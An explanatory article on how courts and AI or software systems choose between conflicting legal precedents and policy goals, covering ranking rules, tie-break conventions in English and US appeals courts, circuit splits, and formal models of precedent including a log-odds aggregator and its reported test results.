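# How an AI system would choose between conflicting legal authorities or policy goals, and who should make that choice

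## What it means for legal authorities or policy goals to conflict

Courts and public agencies decide disputes by applying legal authorities, which are the statutes, regulations and earlier judgments that count as reasons in law. The authorities that bear on a dispute usually support the same outcome, but sometimes they conflict. Two courts may have ruled for opposite sides on nearly the same facts, or a statute may set an agency two goals when achieving more of one means achieving less of the other. Judges and officials have old methods for handling such conflicts, ranging from strict rules to general instructions to think carefully.

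Agencies now use software to calculate benefits and sort claims by risk, and lawyers and officials use language models (AI systems trained on text that produce written answers) to summarise the law and draft decisions. When authorities conflict, which one prevails depends on a ranking rule, a numerical weight, an instruction, a tendency the model learned in training, or the decision of a person who reads the output. People often confuse the question of whether a system can choose well between conflicting authorities with the question of whether it is entitled to choose at all. The answers to both depend on the kind of conflict, which lawyers already have a fairly precise vocabulary to describe.

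### Authority, precedent and discretion

An authority is binding if the decision-maker must follow it, and persuasive if they may but need not. A precedent is an earlier judgment that a court treats as a reason, often a binding one, for deciding a later case the same way. Whether a precedent binds depends mostly on the rank of the court that made it. In *Willers v Joyce*, Lord Neuberger (2016) explained for the UK Supreme Court that Circuit Judges in England and Wales must follow the High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court on points of law. High Court judges must follow the two courts above them, and the Court of Appeal must follow the Supreme Court.

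A court must follow a binding decision even when it disagrees with it. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *NLRB Tribe Dispute Heading for En Banc Review* describes how two panels of one US federal appeals court were considering at the same time whether federal labour law covers casinos run by Native American tribes. Two weeks after the first panel issued its decision, the second wrote that it disagreed but decided its own case the same way because the earlier decision bound it.

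The same judges can issue both binding and persuasive decisions. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council sits in London as the final court of appeal for some Commonwealth countries and British territories, and most of its members are usually Supreme Court justices. English judges give its decisions great weight but are not bound by them, because it is not a UK court.

A court that does not want to follow a precedent can try to distinguish it, which means declining to apply it because the new case differs in a legally relevant way. The precedent then stays in force for other cases. A court with enough power can instead overrule the precedent, declaring that courts should no longer follow it. This power also depends on the court's rank, but even the House of Lords, the UK's final court before the Supreme Court, treated its own decisions as binding until 1966, when it announced that it would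 depart from them where that seemed right. Lord Neuberger stressed that the final court uses this freedom sparingly, and that it needs more reason to overrule a precedent than a new set of judges taking a different view of the law.

Conflict is different from discretion, which is the legal power to choose among several lawful outcomes. For example, a statute may let an agency accept a late application if the agency thinks it reasonable to do so. Within limits, the agency can lawfully accept or refuse. A judge who faces two conflicting binding precedents formally has no such choice, yet cannot follow both.

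### A late benefit claim

An invented example shows how two precedents can put a decision-maker in this position. A woman applies for a public benefit more than a year after the deadline because a letter from the agency misled her. The law allows some late claims and refuses others, and two earlier judgments from courts of equal rank are relevant to hers.

Both claimants had been misled and were over a year late. In Case 1, the agency's letter had misled the claimant and the agency had also warned her. She won. In Case 2, the claimant was ill, and the agency won.

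| | Misled by the agency | Ill | Over a year late | Warned | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Claimant |
| Case 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Agency |
| New claim | Yes | No | Yes | No | Undecided |

The new claimant's lawyer relies on Case 1, arguing that if a claimant won despite a warning, one whom nobody warned should win more easily. The agency's lawyer relies on Case 2, arguing equally well that if a claimant lost despite being ill, a healthy one should lose more easily. Neither lawyer can distinguish the other's case, because the new claim differs from Case 1 only in that nobody warned the claimant, which helps the claimant, and from Case 2 only in that the claimant is healthy, which helps the agency. Formal models of precedent make this argument exact. Whoever decides the claim will depart from one of the two judgments.

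### Four situations that look alike

People describe several different predicaments as a conflict of law, and the differences matter for what a machine could be asked to do.

Many conflicts are only apparent, because a ranking rule settles them. In *Willers v Joyce*, the trial judge faced a House of Lords decision from 2000 whose reasoning would end the claim and a more recent Privy Council decision whose reasoning would let it continue. The two were inconsistent, but only the House of Lords decision bound her. Some earlier cases suggested that a judge could still follow the Privy Council if it was a foregone conclusion that the Supreme Court would do the same. The Supreme Court rejected that approach. Lord Neuberger reasoned that lawyers could argue at length about what was foregone, whereas a strict rule leaves nothing to argue about and a party who dislikes the result can ask for permission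 to appeal. He left one exception, for cases in which the Privy Council decides a point of English law and expressly directs English courts to treat its decision as the law.

An unclear text is a different problem from a conflict, because there is only one authority and its meaning is in doubt. Koopmans (2012), writing on a blog about appeals, described a US criminal statute that punishes someone who "knowingly" engages in a sexual act with a person who is incapable of understanding or refusing it. The wording leaves unclear whether the defendant must have known about the incapacity or only about the act. A court has to settle this by interpreting the statute, because a rule for ranking authorities doesn't apply.

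In an open conflict, two or more authorities apply, they require different results, and there is no accepted rule for ranking them. The late benefit claim is an open conflict as long as only the two judgments are available. An unclear text can also lead to an open conflict when courts of equal rank read it differently. This happened with the criminal statute when two panels of the same appeals court published opposing opinions on it on the same day.

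Policy goals conflict in yet another way, because a goal can count for more or less, while an authority, at least in principle, either decides a case or does not. A benefits agency may have a duty to pay everyone who is entitled and also a duty to protect public money from claims that it can no longer check. It also wants its decisions to be both quick and careful. These goals do not logically contradict each other, and the agency can pursue all of them to some degree, but someone has to decide how much of one to give up for another. The legislature may have made that choice itself, for instance by setting a deadline of exactly thirteen months. If it gave the agency discretion instead, the agency has to choose, either case by case or through a general policy.

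This affects what counts as an error. If a system follows the Privy Council against the House of Lords, any English lawyer could point out the mistake. Preferring Case 1 to Case 2 is also a choice, but it may not be a mistake.

### Ranking rules and how they collide

Most legal systems use three rules to rank conflicting authorities. A higher authority prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*) because lower bodies owe their powers to higher ones. A later authority prevails over an earlier one (*lex posterior*) because a legislature that can make a law can also change it. A specific authority prevails over a general one (*lex specialis*) because lawmakers who addressed a particular situation presumably gave it more thought than those who covered it only in a general provision.

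Rank is normally the strongest of the three. A ministry cannot undo a statute by issuing a later, more detailed regulation. But rank does not always settle the matter. A US appeals court may have a precedent that a later Supreme Court decision weakens without overruling. Dickman (2020), in *Conflicts of Precedent*, points out that the appeals courts disagree about whether an ordinary panel of judges may then drop the precedent without asking the full court. Some allow it. The Eleventh Circuit is stricter and does not let a panel abandon circuit precedent unless the Supreme Court has decided the point. Conflicting reasoning in a Supreme Court decision on another issue is not enough.

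The rule that a later Act prevails over an earlier one can conflict more directly with the rule that a specific Act prevails over a general one. Suppose that an Act of 2005 gives bereaved spouses two years to claim a bereavement benefit, and that an Act of 2020 requires everyone who claims any benefit to apply within six months. Neither Act mentions the other. If a widow applies after fourteen months, her claim is too late under the first rule, because the 2020 Act prevails, but in time under the second, because the 2005 Act prevails.

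Lawyers traditionally settle this conflict between ranking rules with a further rule, that a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one. Under that rule the widow is in time. But it is only a presumption. If the 2020 Act lists exceptions and omits bereavement benefit, or if its whole purpose was to replace a patchwork of deadlines with a single one, a court may well conclude that the legislature meant to abolish the two-year period. The judge is then interpreting the laws to work out what the legislature intended, rather than ranking them.

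It may not even be obvious which law is more specific. A third Act might give a three-month extension to claimants of any benefit who fall seriously ill. For a widow who is ill, the 2005 Act is more specific about the benefit and the third Act is more specific about the person, so neither is a special case of the other. When writing these rules into software, it is easy to record the dates and ranks of laws, but deciding which law is more specific requires a judgment about each pair.

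### How legal systems break ties

When two judgments of equal rank conflict, somebody needs a tie-break, and legal systems have not agreed on one.

In England the starting point is still the Court of Appeal's decision in *Young v Bristol Aeroplane Company Ltd* (1944). Six judges held that the Court of Appeal must follow its own previous decisions, and that the full court has no more freedom in this than a division of three judges. They allowed three exceptions. The court must refuse to follow a decision of its own that is inconsistent with a decision of the House of Lords. It need not follow a decision given *per incuriam*, which *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) explains as one reached in ignorance of a binding authority. And where two of its own decisions conflict, the court is "entitled and bound to decide" which of them it will follow. The judges must therefore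 choose, but the exception gives no criterion, such as date, for the choice.

In England, by contrast, a High Court judge is not strictly obliged to follow another High Court judge, but should generally do so unless there is a powerful reason not to. If two of them have already disagreed, Lord Neuberger wrote, the next judge should follow the second decision unless there are cogent reasons not to. An older case reported in Estates Gazette helps explain why. The lawyers on both sides had told Mr Justice Nourse that he was free to choose between two conflicting decisions. He checked for himself and found a rule of Mr Justice Denning's that a judge should prefer the later decision if its author had fully considered the earlier one. On this reasoning, the date matters only because the later judge had seen both sides of the disagreement, which the earlier judge could not have done.

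The thirteen US federal appeals courts, known as circuits, mostly do the reverse. *"The Law of the Circuit" Revisited* (Hellman) describes how three judges drawn at random hear each case, and how their decision binds later panels unless it is overruled by the Supreme Court or by the circuit *en banc*, which in most circuits means all of the active judges sitting together. A panel can thus make law for the whole circuit even if most of the circuit's judges disagree. Conflicts between panels still arise, though they are not supposed to. *Resolving Intra-Circuit Splits in the Federal Courts of Appeal* (Duvall, 2008) gives several explanations: the second panel did not find the earlier case, distinguished it on an immaterial difference, or (more controversially) left it out on purpose to reach another result.

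In most circuits, Duvall found, a third panel facing two conflicting decisions first tries to reconcile them, and if that fails, it follows the earlier one. The Fourth Circuit (2022) quoted its own version of the rule, under which the first case to decide the issue governs until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it. The Ninth Circuit required the panel to call for the full court to hear the case. The Eighth Circuit let the panel choose between the decisions, much as the English Court of Appeal does, until 2011, when it also began following the earlier decision.

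In *Farmer v. FilmTec Corporation* (2026), whether the Eighth Circuit could consider the merits of an appeal depended on which of two conflicting precedents it followed. Darran Farmer lost an employment discrimination case in September 2024 and had thirty days to appeal. About four weeks later, he asked the trial court for permission to file a motion for reconsideration. The court refused on 19 November, sixty days after the judgment, and he appealed the same day. A 1999 panel decision had treated a request like his as equivalent to a motion to alter the judgment, so that the time for appeal ran from the refusal. A 2024 panel decision held that a motion to reconsider does not extend the time. Both cases involved the same local rule, and the 2024 panel had neither cited nor distinguished the 1999 decision. The Eighth Circuit concluded that the two decisions conflicted, followed the older one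 and held the appeal timely, though Farmer then lost on the merits. If it had followed the 2024 decision, it would have dismissed the appeal without considering the merits.

When two statutes conflict, the later one prevails, but when two panel decisions conflict, the earlier one does. Bexis (2017), writing on a law blog about the Third Circuit, notes that the court itself has remarked on this contrast. The rules differ because a legislature can repeal its own statutes, while a panel cannot overrule an earlier panel. On this view, a panel decision that contradicts an earlier one has no effect from the start.

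Judge Niemeyer of the Fourth Circuit, whose argument Duvall reports, rejected that reasoning. He argued that judges invented the rule that panels must follow earlier panels, whereas Congress authorised panels of three to decide cases, so the second panel had the authority to act even if it acted unwisely. In his view, a third panel that disregards the second panel's decision has in effect overruled it, which the rule forbids, so it might as well choose based on reasons rather than dates. Defenders of the earlier-decision rule answer that a free choice rewards a panel for deliberately creating a conflict and lets later panels switch between the two lines of cases as they please. They also point out that anyone can check which decision came first. But they cannot claim that the rule tends to find the better decision, because it applies whether or not the first panel was right.

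The tie-break decides the late benefit claim. Suppose that Case 1, which the claimant won, came first.

| Where Case 1 and Case 2 come from | Tie-break | The new claimant |
|---|---|---|
| Two panels of the Eighth Circuit | The earlier decision controls | Wins |
| Two English High Court judges, with a third now deciding | The later decision, absent cogent reasons | Probably loses |
| The English Court of Appeal, now deciding again | The court chooses | May win or lose |
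| Two panels of the Ninth Circuit, on Duvall's account | The full court decides | Waits |

Swapping the dates also swaps the first two results, although nothing about the claimant has changed. A designer can easily get this wrong. Di Florio and colleagues' mathematical model of precedent follows the most recent decision of the highest court, a principle they ascribe to courts in the United States. That principle fits a court that can overrule itself, but not conflicting panels within a circuit.

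Tie-breaks can also fail. The two Eighth Circuit panels that disagreed about "knowingly" ruled on the same day in December 2012, so neither opinion was earlier and the earlier-decision rule, which the court had adopted only a year before, could not settle the conflict. Di Florio and colleagues' model treats judgments from the same day, or even the same week, as simultaneous, because neither court could have taken the other's reasons into account, and it leaves the conflict between them unresolved. Judges may also disagree about the tie-break itself. FMG Law's *The Prior Panel Rule* describes a Florida appeals court which has held that a later panel may not overrule an earlier one, although one of its own judges has suggested that trial courts should follow the later of two conflicting decisions. The firm advises lawyers that whether a panel follows the earlier precedent probably depends on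 which judges are on it.

### Splits between circuits

A conflict between circuits differs from one within a circuit because a circuit's decisions bind only the trial courts in its own region and are merely persuasive elsewhere. Two circuits can therefore give the same federal statute different meanings, each binding on its own trial courts. Americans call this a circuit split. The conflict is open for the country as a whole, but not for a trial judge, who follows her own circuit. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2026) describes the effect as the nonuniform application of federal law to people in similar situations. If Case 1 came from one circuit and Case 2 from another, whether the new claimant won would depend on where she brought her case.

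The Supreme Court can end a split by deciding the question itself. It chooses most of its own cases, and Rinder (2026), in *Resolving Circuit Splits*, notes that a split influences that choice and that the Court's Rule 10 formally lists it as a consideration. But the circuits issue thousands of precedential decisions a year, and the Court reviews relatively few. Congress can also end a split by amending the statute that the circuits read differently, and a circuit's full court can end its part in one by overruling the decision that caused the disagreement. Even so, the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* counted more than 100 splits that emerged or widened in 2025 and were still unresolved early the next year.

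A language model or benefits program that gives one answer for the whole United States therefore applies one side's view in each of these disagreements that bears on its answer, perhaps without anyone noticing. The Supreme Court and Congress are the institutions with the power to choose a side for the whole country.

### Three kinds of system, and two ways to use them

The systems that take part in legal decisions fall roughly into three kinds, and many real products combine them.

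Some AI systems run on hand-coded rules. Programmers translate a statute into conditions and consequences. For example, the program might refuse a claim that is more than a year late unless the agency misled the claimant. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone who can read the code can see which rule overrides which. The programmers settled the conflicts in advance. If they did not foresee a conflict, the program may stop or apply whichever rule comes first in the code.

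A statistical score uses thousands of past claims to estimate how likely a new claim is to have a problem such as error or fraud. Officials or programmers then set a threshold above which the score triggers some action. Such a score cannot treat a precedent as binding. Case 1 and Case 2 would be two rows of data with no more influence than any others, and if the agency has mostly refused late claims, the score will tend to reflect that. Policy goals enter through the weights and the threshold. A lower threshold catches more bad claims but also delays more good ones.

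A language model takes the two judgments and the new claim as text, and writes an answer with reasons. It can handle facts that no programmer listed, and it can argue for either side of the late benefit claim. A user can instruct it to apply a particular court's tie-break. Without such an instruction, the choice depends on what the model learned in training and how the user worded the question. It may then be impossible to identify a line of code or a single number that settled the choice.

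Any of these systems can advise an official or make automated decisions. In an advisory role, a person must consider the system's output, and may reject it, before any decision takes effect. In an automated decision, the output takes effect by itself, though the claimant may be able to appeal afterwards. Some laws restrict automated decisions. The distinction depends on the procedure around the software, so the same program can be advisory in one office and automated in another. Some arrangements are harder to classify. An agency might let a program grant claims on its own but require an official to review every refusal. The decision on the late claim would then be automated if the program followed Case 1 and granted it, but the program's output would be advisory if it followed Case 2 and refused. Or an official might have formal power to reject each recommendation but have several hundred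 to get through in a day, which leaves little time to consider each one.

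## How formal models of precedent handle conflicting cases

A program that follows case law needs an exact test for when an earlier judgment settles a new case. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law have written several such tests, most of them on the assumption that earlier judgments never contradict one another. Newer models drop this assumption, but they produce different winners in the late benefit claim because they use different information about the two judgments.

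### When a new case is at least as strong as an old one

The models describe each case by its factors, which are fact patterns that favour one side. In the late benefit claim, being misled and being ill favour the claimant, while applying over a year late and having received a warning favour the agency. With the claimant's factors before the bar and the agency's after it, the cases are:

- Case 1: {misled | late, warned}, won by the claimant
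- Case 2: {misled, ill | late}, won by the agency
- New claim: {misled | late}

The simplest test is the result model, which the philosopher John Horty put into formal terms. It uses the facts and outcome of a precedent but ignores the court's reasons. A precedent forces the same outcome if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) defines "at least as strong" to mean that the new case has every factor that favoured the winner in the precedent and no factor for the loser that the precedent lacked.

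The claimant in Case 1 won with a single factor, misled, which the new claim also has. The only factor for the agency in the new claim, late, was also present in Case 1. The new claim is therefore at least as strong as the one in Case 1, so Case 1 forces a decision in the new claimant's favour.

The agency won Case 2 with a single factor, late, which is also present in the new claim. The new claim's only factor for the claimant, misled, was also present in Case 2. The new claim is therefore at least as strong for the agency as Case 2 was, so Case 2 forces a decision against the claimant.

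The two judgments conflicted before anyone brought the new claim. Case 2 had everything that favoured the claimant in Case 1, plus an illness, and it lacked the warning, so under Case 1 the claimant should have won it. Di Florio and colleagues prove that whenever two precedents force opposite results in a new case under this test, each precedent also applies to the other. The proof chains the sets of factors together. The claimant's factors in Case 1 are all in the new claim, and those in the new claim are all in Case 2, while the agency's factors in Case 2 are all in the new claim, and those in the new claim are all in Case 1. Whichever court decided second therefore departed from the first judgment, whether or not it knew of that judgment or was free to depart from it.

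### Reasons, and what makes a case base inconsistent

The reason model takes into account that courts usually explain why the winner won. Horty developed it from earlier work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. In this model, a case consists of the facts, the outcome, and the reason, which is the set of factors favoring the winner on which the court relied. The court's decision ranks that reason above every set of factors the loser could have cited on those facts. Any larger set of factors that includes the reason also ranks above them.

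Precedents bind more widely under the reason model than under the result model. In Mullins's running example, an airline refuses to carry a passenger's dog. The dog poses a hygiene risk, but it is an assistance animal and on a leash. The court finds for the passenger, and the only reason it gives is that the dog is an assistance animal. The next passenger has an assistance dog that poses the same risk but is not on a leash. Under the result model, the second court is free to decide either way, because the new case lacks a factor that favoured the first passenger. Under the reason model, it must find for the passenger, because the first court ranked "assistance animal" above "hygiene risk" without mentioning the leash. The airline can avoid this result only by pointing to a new factor in its favour.

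In the late benefit cases each winner had only one factor, so each court had only one possible reason. Case 1 ranks {misled} above {late}, {warned} and {late, warned}. Case 2 ranks {late} above {misled}, {ill} and {misled, ill}. Together they rank {misled} both above and below {late}. A case base, the set of decided cases from which a model reasons, is inconsistent when, as here, it ranks each of two reasons above the other. The two judgments contradict each other on four pairs of reasons, each matching {misled} or {misled, ill} with {late} or {late, warned}.

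In its original form, the reason model allowed a court to make any decision that kept the case base consistent. Once the case base contains a contradiction, adding another case cannot remove it, so no decision would be permissible in any new dispute, even one unrelated to late claims.

### Adding no new contradictions

Horty suggested a weaker rule, and Canavotto worked out its consequences in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*. Under this rule, a court may decide a case in any way that adds no new contradictions to the case base. When the case base is consistent, the weaker rule gives the same answers as the original.

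Canavotto proves that under the weaker rule a court always has at least one permissible decision, however many contradictions the earlier cases contain. The rule never requires the court to decide for both sides at once; it either requires a decision for one side or lets the court choose between them.

A program can test whether a proposed decision is permissible by looking for precedents that support or defeat it. A precedent supports the decision if it went the same way, its reason is part of the reason now proposed, and the losing side has no factor now that it lacked then. A precedent defeats the decision if it went the other way for a reason that is also present in the new case, and the reason now proposed was present in the precedent and lost. The court may make any proposed decision unless at least one precedent defeats it and none supports it.

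This shortcut can save software a lot of computation. Applying the definition directly means checking every pair of opposing reasons, and the number of pairs doubles with each additional factor, reaching over a million with ten factors on each side. Looking for supporters and defeaters takes at most one comparison for each precedent that went the other way and two for each that went the same way.

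For the late claim, Case 1 supports a decision for the claimant and Case 2 supports a decision for the agency. Each case defeats the decision the other supports. Because each decision has a supporting case, the court may make either.

Contradictory precedents can still force a result. Canavotto gives an example about tax residence. Mr A and Mrs B had each spent only one month in a foreign country and had a permanent job there. Mr A lost because his stay was so short. Mrs B, who had also opened a bank account there, won because of her job. Mr C has the same job and the same short stay, but he still owns a house in his home country. Mr A's case defeats any decision in Mr C's favour, and Mrs B's case does not support one because she had no house at home, so Mr C must lose. In the same way, if the late claimant had also been caring for a dying parent, the agency could no longer rely on Case 2,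 because the claimant in that case had no such burden. Only Case 1 could then support a decision, so she would have to win.

When a court may decide either way, Canavotto suggests counting each decision's supporters and defeaters. A decision is better than its rival if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. The late claim is a tie, because each side has one supporter and one defeater. But suppose a third court had found for a claimant who was misled, late and careless with her papers. In the late claim, the claimant would then have two supporters and one defeater, and the agency one supporter and two defeaters, so the count would favour the claimant.

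The weakness of this criterion is that it counts every judgment equally. Two rulings from trial judges outnumber one from a supreme court, and a frequently litigated issue builds up a bigger count than an equally important one that is rarely litigated. Canavotto also leaves some comparisons open, because a court can often justify the same outcome by several reasons. One reason for the claimant might beat the agency's best reason while another loses to it.

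### Court hierarchy and time

Di Florio and colleagues' model includes the court and date of each precedent, which Canavotto's count leaves out. The designer lists the courts and records which ranks above which and, separately, which binds which, because some courts bind themselves and others do not. The model then works by elimination.

1. Find the earlier cases that are relevant to the new one, for example by the result model's test.
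2. Remove those whose courts do not bind the court now deciding.
3. Remove those that a court with the necessary power has since overruled.
4. Remove those that the deciding court itself gave *per incuriam*, in ignorance of a binding authority.
5. From what is left, take the decisions of the highest court, and from these the latest.

The procedure gives a single answer if at least one binding precedent survives the first four steps and no two of the highest court's surviving precedents were decided at the same time. It gives no answer if no precedent survives, and it leaves both outcomes open if two simultaneous precedents point in opposite directions.

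The model has no record of what the judges knew, so its *per incuriam* step infers ignorance from the outcome. A decision counts as *per incuriam* if it went against a binding precedent, unless an equally recent or later binding precedent supported it. But the precedent it went against might itself have been *per incuriam*, in which case the court was free to ignore it. This makes the step harder to compute than it looks, because the check has to run backwards through the whole chain of cases. The check also treats a court that read the earlier judgment and distinguished it badly the same as one that never found it, although only the second was ignorant.

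Courts may disregard their own *per incuriam* decisions, but a lower court must follow a higher court's decision even if it was *per incuriam*. Di Florio and colleagues take this from *Cassell v Broome*, an English case which confirmed that the Court of Appeal could not disregard a House of Lords decision on that ground.

Because of this asymmetry, the outcome of the late claim depends on which court hears it. Suppose both judgments come from the Court of Appeal, Case 1 came first, and the court had no power to overrule itself. Case 1 was binding on the court in Case 2, but the court decided the other way, so Case 2 is *per incuriam*. If the new claim comes before the Court of Appeal, the court disregards Case 2, follows Case 1 and finds for the claimant. If it comes before the High Court, the judge cannot disregard either case and must follow the later one, so the agency wins. The claimant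 would therefore lose in the High Court and then win on appeal, with no change in the facts or the law.

*Young v Bristol Aeroplane* lets the Court of Appeal choose between its own conflicting decisions, but the model also removes that choice. Di Florio and colleagues prove that, if relevance follows the result model and no two cases are simultaneous, at least one of two conflicting precedents that reach the last step must be *per incuriam*. A court choosing between its own precedents would already have dropped that one.

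For a later panel of a US appeals court, the same filter happens to match the rule that the earlier panel's decision controls. But under the filter, a trial court below that panel would follow the later decision, contrary to the Fourth Circuit's version of that rule.

### A logic for checking predictions

In *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025) turn this framework into a formal language for checking statistical software that predicts how courts will rule. Such software learns from past cases, but its predictions are not guaranteed to follow binding precedent.

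Modal logic extends ordinary logic with operators that specify where or when a statement is true. In this version, t(1) means that the plaintiff won and t(0) that the defendant won. H(c, d) means that court c ranks above court d, and B(c, d) means that c's decisions bind d. The operator R∃ means "in at least one relevant case", and other operators mean "in every relevant case" and "now and at every later time". Each case has a name, so a formula can refer to a particular judgment.

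With these, a person can write the formula R∃ t(1) ∧ R∃ t(0), which is true when relevant precedents went both ways. It is true of the late benefit claim if the claimant is the plaintiff, and of the paper's own example about trade secrets. In that example, a company that had taken security measures won although its product could be reverse-engineered and it had disclosed the secret to outsiders. Another company had taken the same measures, and the defendant had obtained its secret by deception, but the company lost because its product could be reverse-engineered. A new case with all four facts is at least as strong for the plaintiff as the first case and at least as strong for the defendant as the second.

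A true formula of this kind is only the first step in the check, since some of the relevant precedents may have no force. In a more complex example with six precedents, Di Florio and colleagues discard two because they come from county courts, whose decisions aren't binding precedent, and another because the Supreme Court later overruled it. They then define potentially binding precedents, their exceptions, and the same principle of hierarchy and time. They offer the logic as a foundation for future verification software. Someone would still have to translate the judgments into factors and enter the rules about the courts.

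### Learning which precedents courts follow

The Log-Odds Precedent Aggregator (LOPA), from Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray's *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, measures how often courts agreed with each precedent in the other cases to which it applied. It does not use rank or date.

One method uses the result model's test to determine which precedents apply to a new case. For each precedent, it counts how many times the precedent applied to another case in the data and the court reached the same outcome, and how many times the court reached the opposite one. These two counts define a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible value of the precedent's reliability is, from 0 to 1. A precedent with 80 matching outcomes and 20 opposite ones has the same average reliability as one with 8 and 2, but its curve is narrower because there is more evidence.

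Precedents often overlap, and counting overlapping ones separately would count the same evidence twice. LOPA therefore keeps one precedent for each distinct set of factors and discards any that another precedent makes redundant. The rest go into a formula for the odds that one side wins, here the claimant:

odds = (p / q)^(1 − K) × ∏ a / (1 − a) × ∏ (1 − b) / b

Here p is the share of past cases that claimants won, q is the share that agencies won, and K is the number of precedents kept. The reliability of each precedent is a if it favors the claimant and b if it favors the agency. The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the values for all such precedents. The formula assumes that, once the true outcome is fixed, each precedent kept is independent evidence.

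To apply this to the late claim with invented numbers, suppose Case 1 applied to ten other claims, of which the claimant won eight, and Case 2 applied to ten others, of which the agency won six. If claimants win half of all cases, the first term is 1, and the claimant's odds are 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a 73% chance of winning. The full method draws many values from each Beta curve and averages the results, so the confidence score also reflects how much evidence there is about each precedent.

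If claimants win only 30% of all cases, the first term rises to 7/3 and the claimant's chance, counterintuitively, increases to 86%. This is because an 80% success rate is stronger evidence for the claimant where claimants usually lose. The agency's 60% success rate under Case 2 is below its 70% average, so Case 2 now counts slightly against the agency.

With only the two judgments, LOPA could not decide the late claim. Each applied to just one other case, the other judgment, which went the opposite way. So each would have one failure and no successes, and the formula would produce no usable number.

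### How well the aggregator predicted

Morello and colleagues tested it on 201 US court opinions about whether police had constitutional grounds to keep holding a driver whom they had stopped and suspected of carrying drugs. Annotators had recorded which of 18 factors were present in each case, such as nervous behaviour or inconsistent answers, and whether the court found enough suspicion, which it did in about 62% of cases. All of the factors favour the prosecution, so a precedent in which the court found enough suspicion applies to any new case with at least the same factors. A precedent in which the court did not find enough suspicion applies to any new case with no factors beyond those in the precedent.

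They split the opinions at random thirty times, each time training on 80% and testing on the remaining forty or so. They compared LOPA with three other ways of using the result model. Strict Binary gives an outcome only if all applicable precedents agree. Binary Majority counts the precedents on each side. Bayesian Individual Majority draws a random vote for each precedent, with a probability of success equal to that precedent's reliability. They also tested a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They measured performance with macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses for each outcome and weights the two outcomes equally. A perfect score is 1.

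| Method | Cases answered | Macro-F1, answered cases | Macro-F1, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Binary | 68.7% | 0.841 | 0.733 |
| Binary Majority | 82.9% | 0.786 | 0.751 |
| Bayesian Individual Majority | 85.9% | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| LOPA | 85.9% | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| Random forest | 100% | 0.740 | 0.740 |

The last column treats every unanswered case as a finding for the prosecution, the more common outcome. LOPA scored highest on that measure, but only 0.003 above simply counting precedents. With so few test cases, that is weak evidence that learned reliability predicts better than counting. The results support the more modest claim that methods able to identify the precedents behind an answer did about as well as a random forest.

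LOPA's other advantages are easier to see in individual cases. In one, a driver was nervous, refused consent to a search and gave suspicious answers, and the annotators recorded a further factor labelled "other". Two applicable precedents favoured the prosecution and one the driver. Binary Majority predicted that the prosecution would win. LOPA discarded one of the prosecution precedents as redundant, rated the driver's precedent as more reliable than the remaining one, and correctly predicted that the driver would win. On average, LOPA cited 2.5 precedents per decision, compared with 6.1 for Bayesian Individual Majority.

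When Morello and colleagues made the model withhold answers with lower confidence scores, macro-F1 on the remaining cases generally rose. The model withheld some answers in cases where all the precedents agreed and gave high scores to some where they conflicted, so agreement among precedents did not by itself show how reliable an answer was.

However, the experiment measured how well LOPA predicts decisions, and a precedent can bind a court that dislikes it. If lower courts keep evading a supreme court ruling, LOPA will learn to give that ruling less weight, even though a judge ought to give it full weight. The dataset also has no dates, so LOPA can detect that a court has overruled a precedent only from that precedent's poor record.

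### The late claim under each repair

Suppose again that the Court of Appeal decided both cases, Case 1 first, and that later courts have treated them as in the invented record above, with claimants winning half of all cases.

| Repair | Extra information it uses | The new claimant |
|---|---|---|
| No new contradictions | None | May win or lose |
| Hierarchy and time, High Court deciding | Ranks, dates, binding powers | Loses |
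| Hierarchy and time, Court of Appeal deciding | Ranks, dates, binding powers | Wins |
| Log-odds aggregator | Outcomes of other cases | Wins, with about 73% confidence |

The disagreement is clearest in the High Court, where hierarchy and time require the judge to follow Case 2, but LOPA predicts a win for the claimant because courts have sided with Case 1 more reliably. Both calculations can be correct, because LOPA predicts what courts tend to do, not what the judge must do. Canavotto's rule permits either result, so the judge cannot use it to choose between them.

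### What the models take as given

Before any of these models can be applied, somebody has to read the judgments and decide which facts are factors and which side each one favours. In the late-claim example, the factor "late" covers every delay over a year, so it applies equally to a claimant who was thirteen months late and one who was nine years late. If Case 2 involved the longer delay, many lawyers would see no conflict with Case 1.

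Morello and colleagues suspect that something similar explains some of the contradictions in their data. One factor, "vehicle contents suggest drugs", covered both a strong smell of marijuana, which tended to appear when the prosecution won, and syringes, which tended to appear when it lost. Splitting or grading that factor would probably remove some of the conflicts. Other researchers have extended the models to factors with degrees, but then somebody has to choose the scale.

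The ranking of courts and the tie-break are also inputs, and they can be hard to enter correctly. Di Florio and colleagues assume for simplicity that the English High Court is bound by its own decisions. Suppose one High Court judge decided Case 1, another later decided Case 2, and a third now has the new claim. Under this assumption, Case 2 is *per incuriam* and the claimant wins. In reality, the third judge would normally follow the later decision, and the claimant would probably lose. If the designer instead enters the High Court as not bound by itself, neither judgment is binding and the model gives no answer. The English convention lies between the two settings. Di Florio and colleagues acknowledge that whether a court's decisions are binding may depend on the context, and they leave a more refined version to future work.

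### When later courts reinterpret a precedent

All of the models also treat a precedent's facts as fixed, and the reason model treats its stated reason as fixed too. Mullins objects that courts do not always keep to the stated reason. A court that wants to avoid a precedent may claim that the earlier decision depended on a fact the first court did not rely on. In the airline example, a later court could say that the first passenger won because her dog was both an assistance animal and on a leash. The precedent would then not cover a dog without a leash.

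Higher courts have done this in practice. An old English doctrine made workers, rather than their employers, liable for injuries to fellow workers. Before the doctrine was abolished, the House of Lords avoided it by reading the earlier cases as applying only to workers engaged in the same activity.

If courts can do this without limit, they can expand the reason in every precedent to include all the factors that favoured the winner. Mullins proves that the reason model then imposes the same constraints as the result model, so the reasons courts state would no longer constrain anyone.

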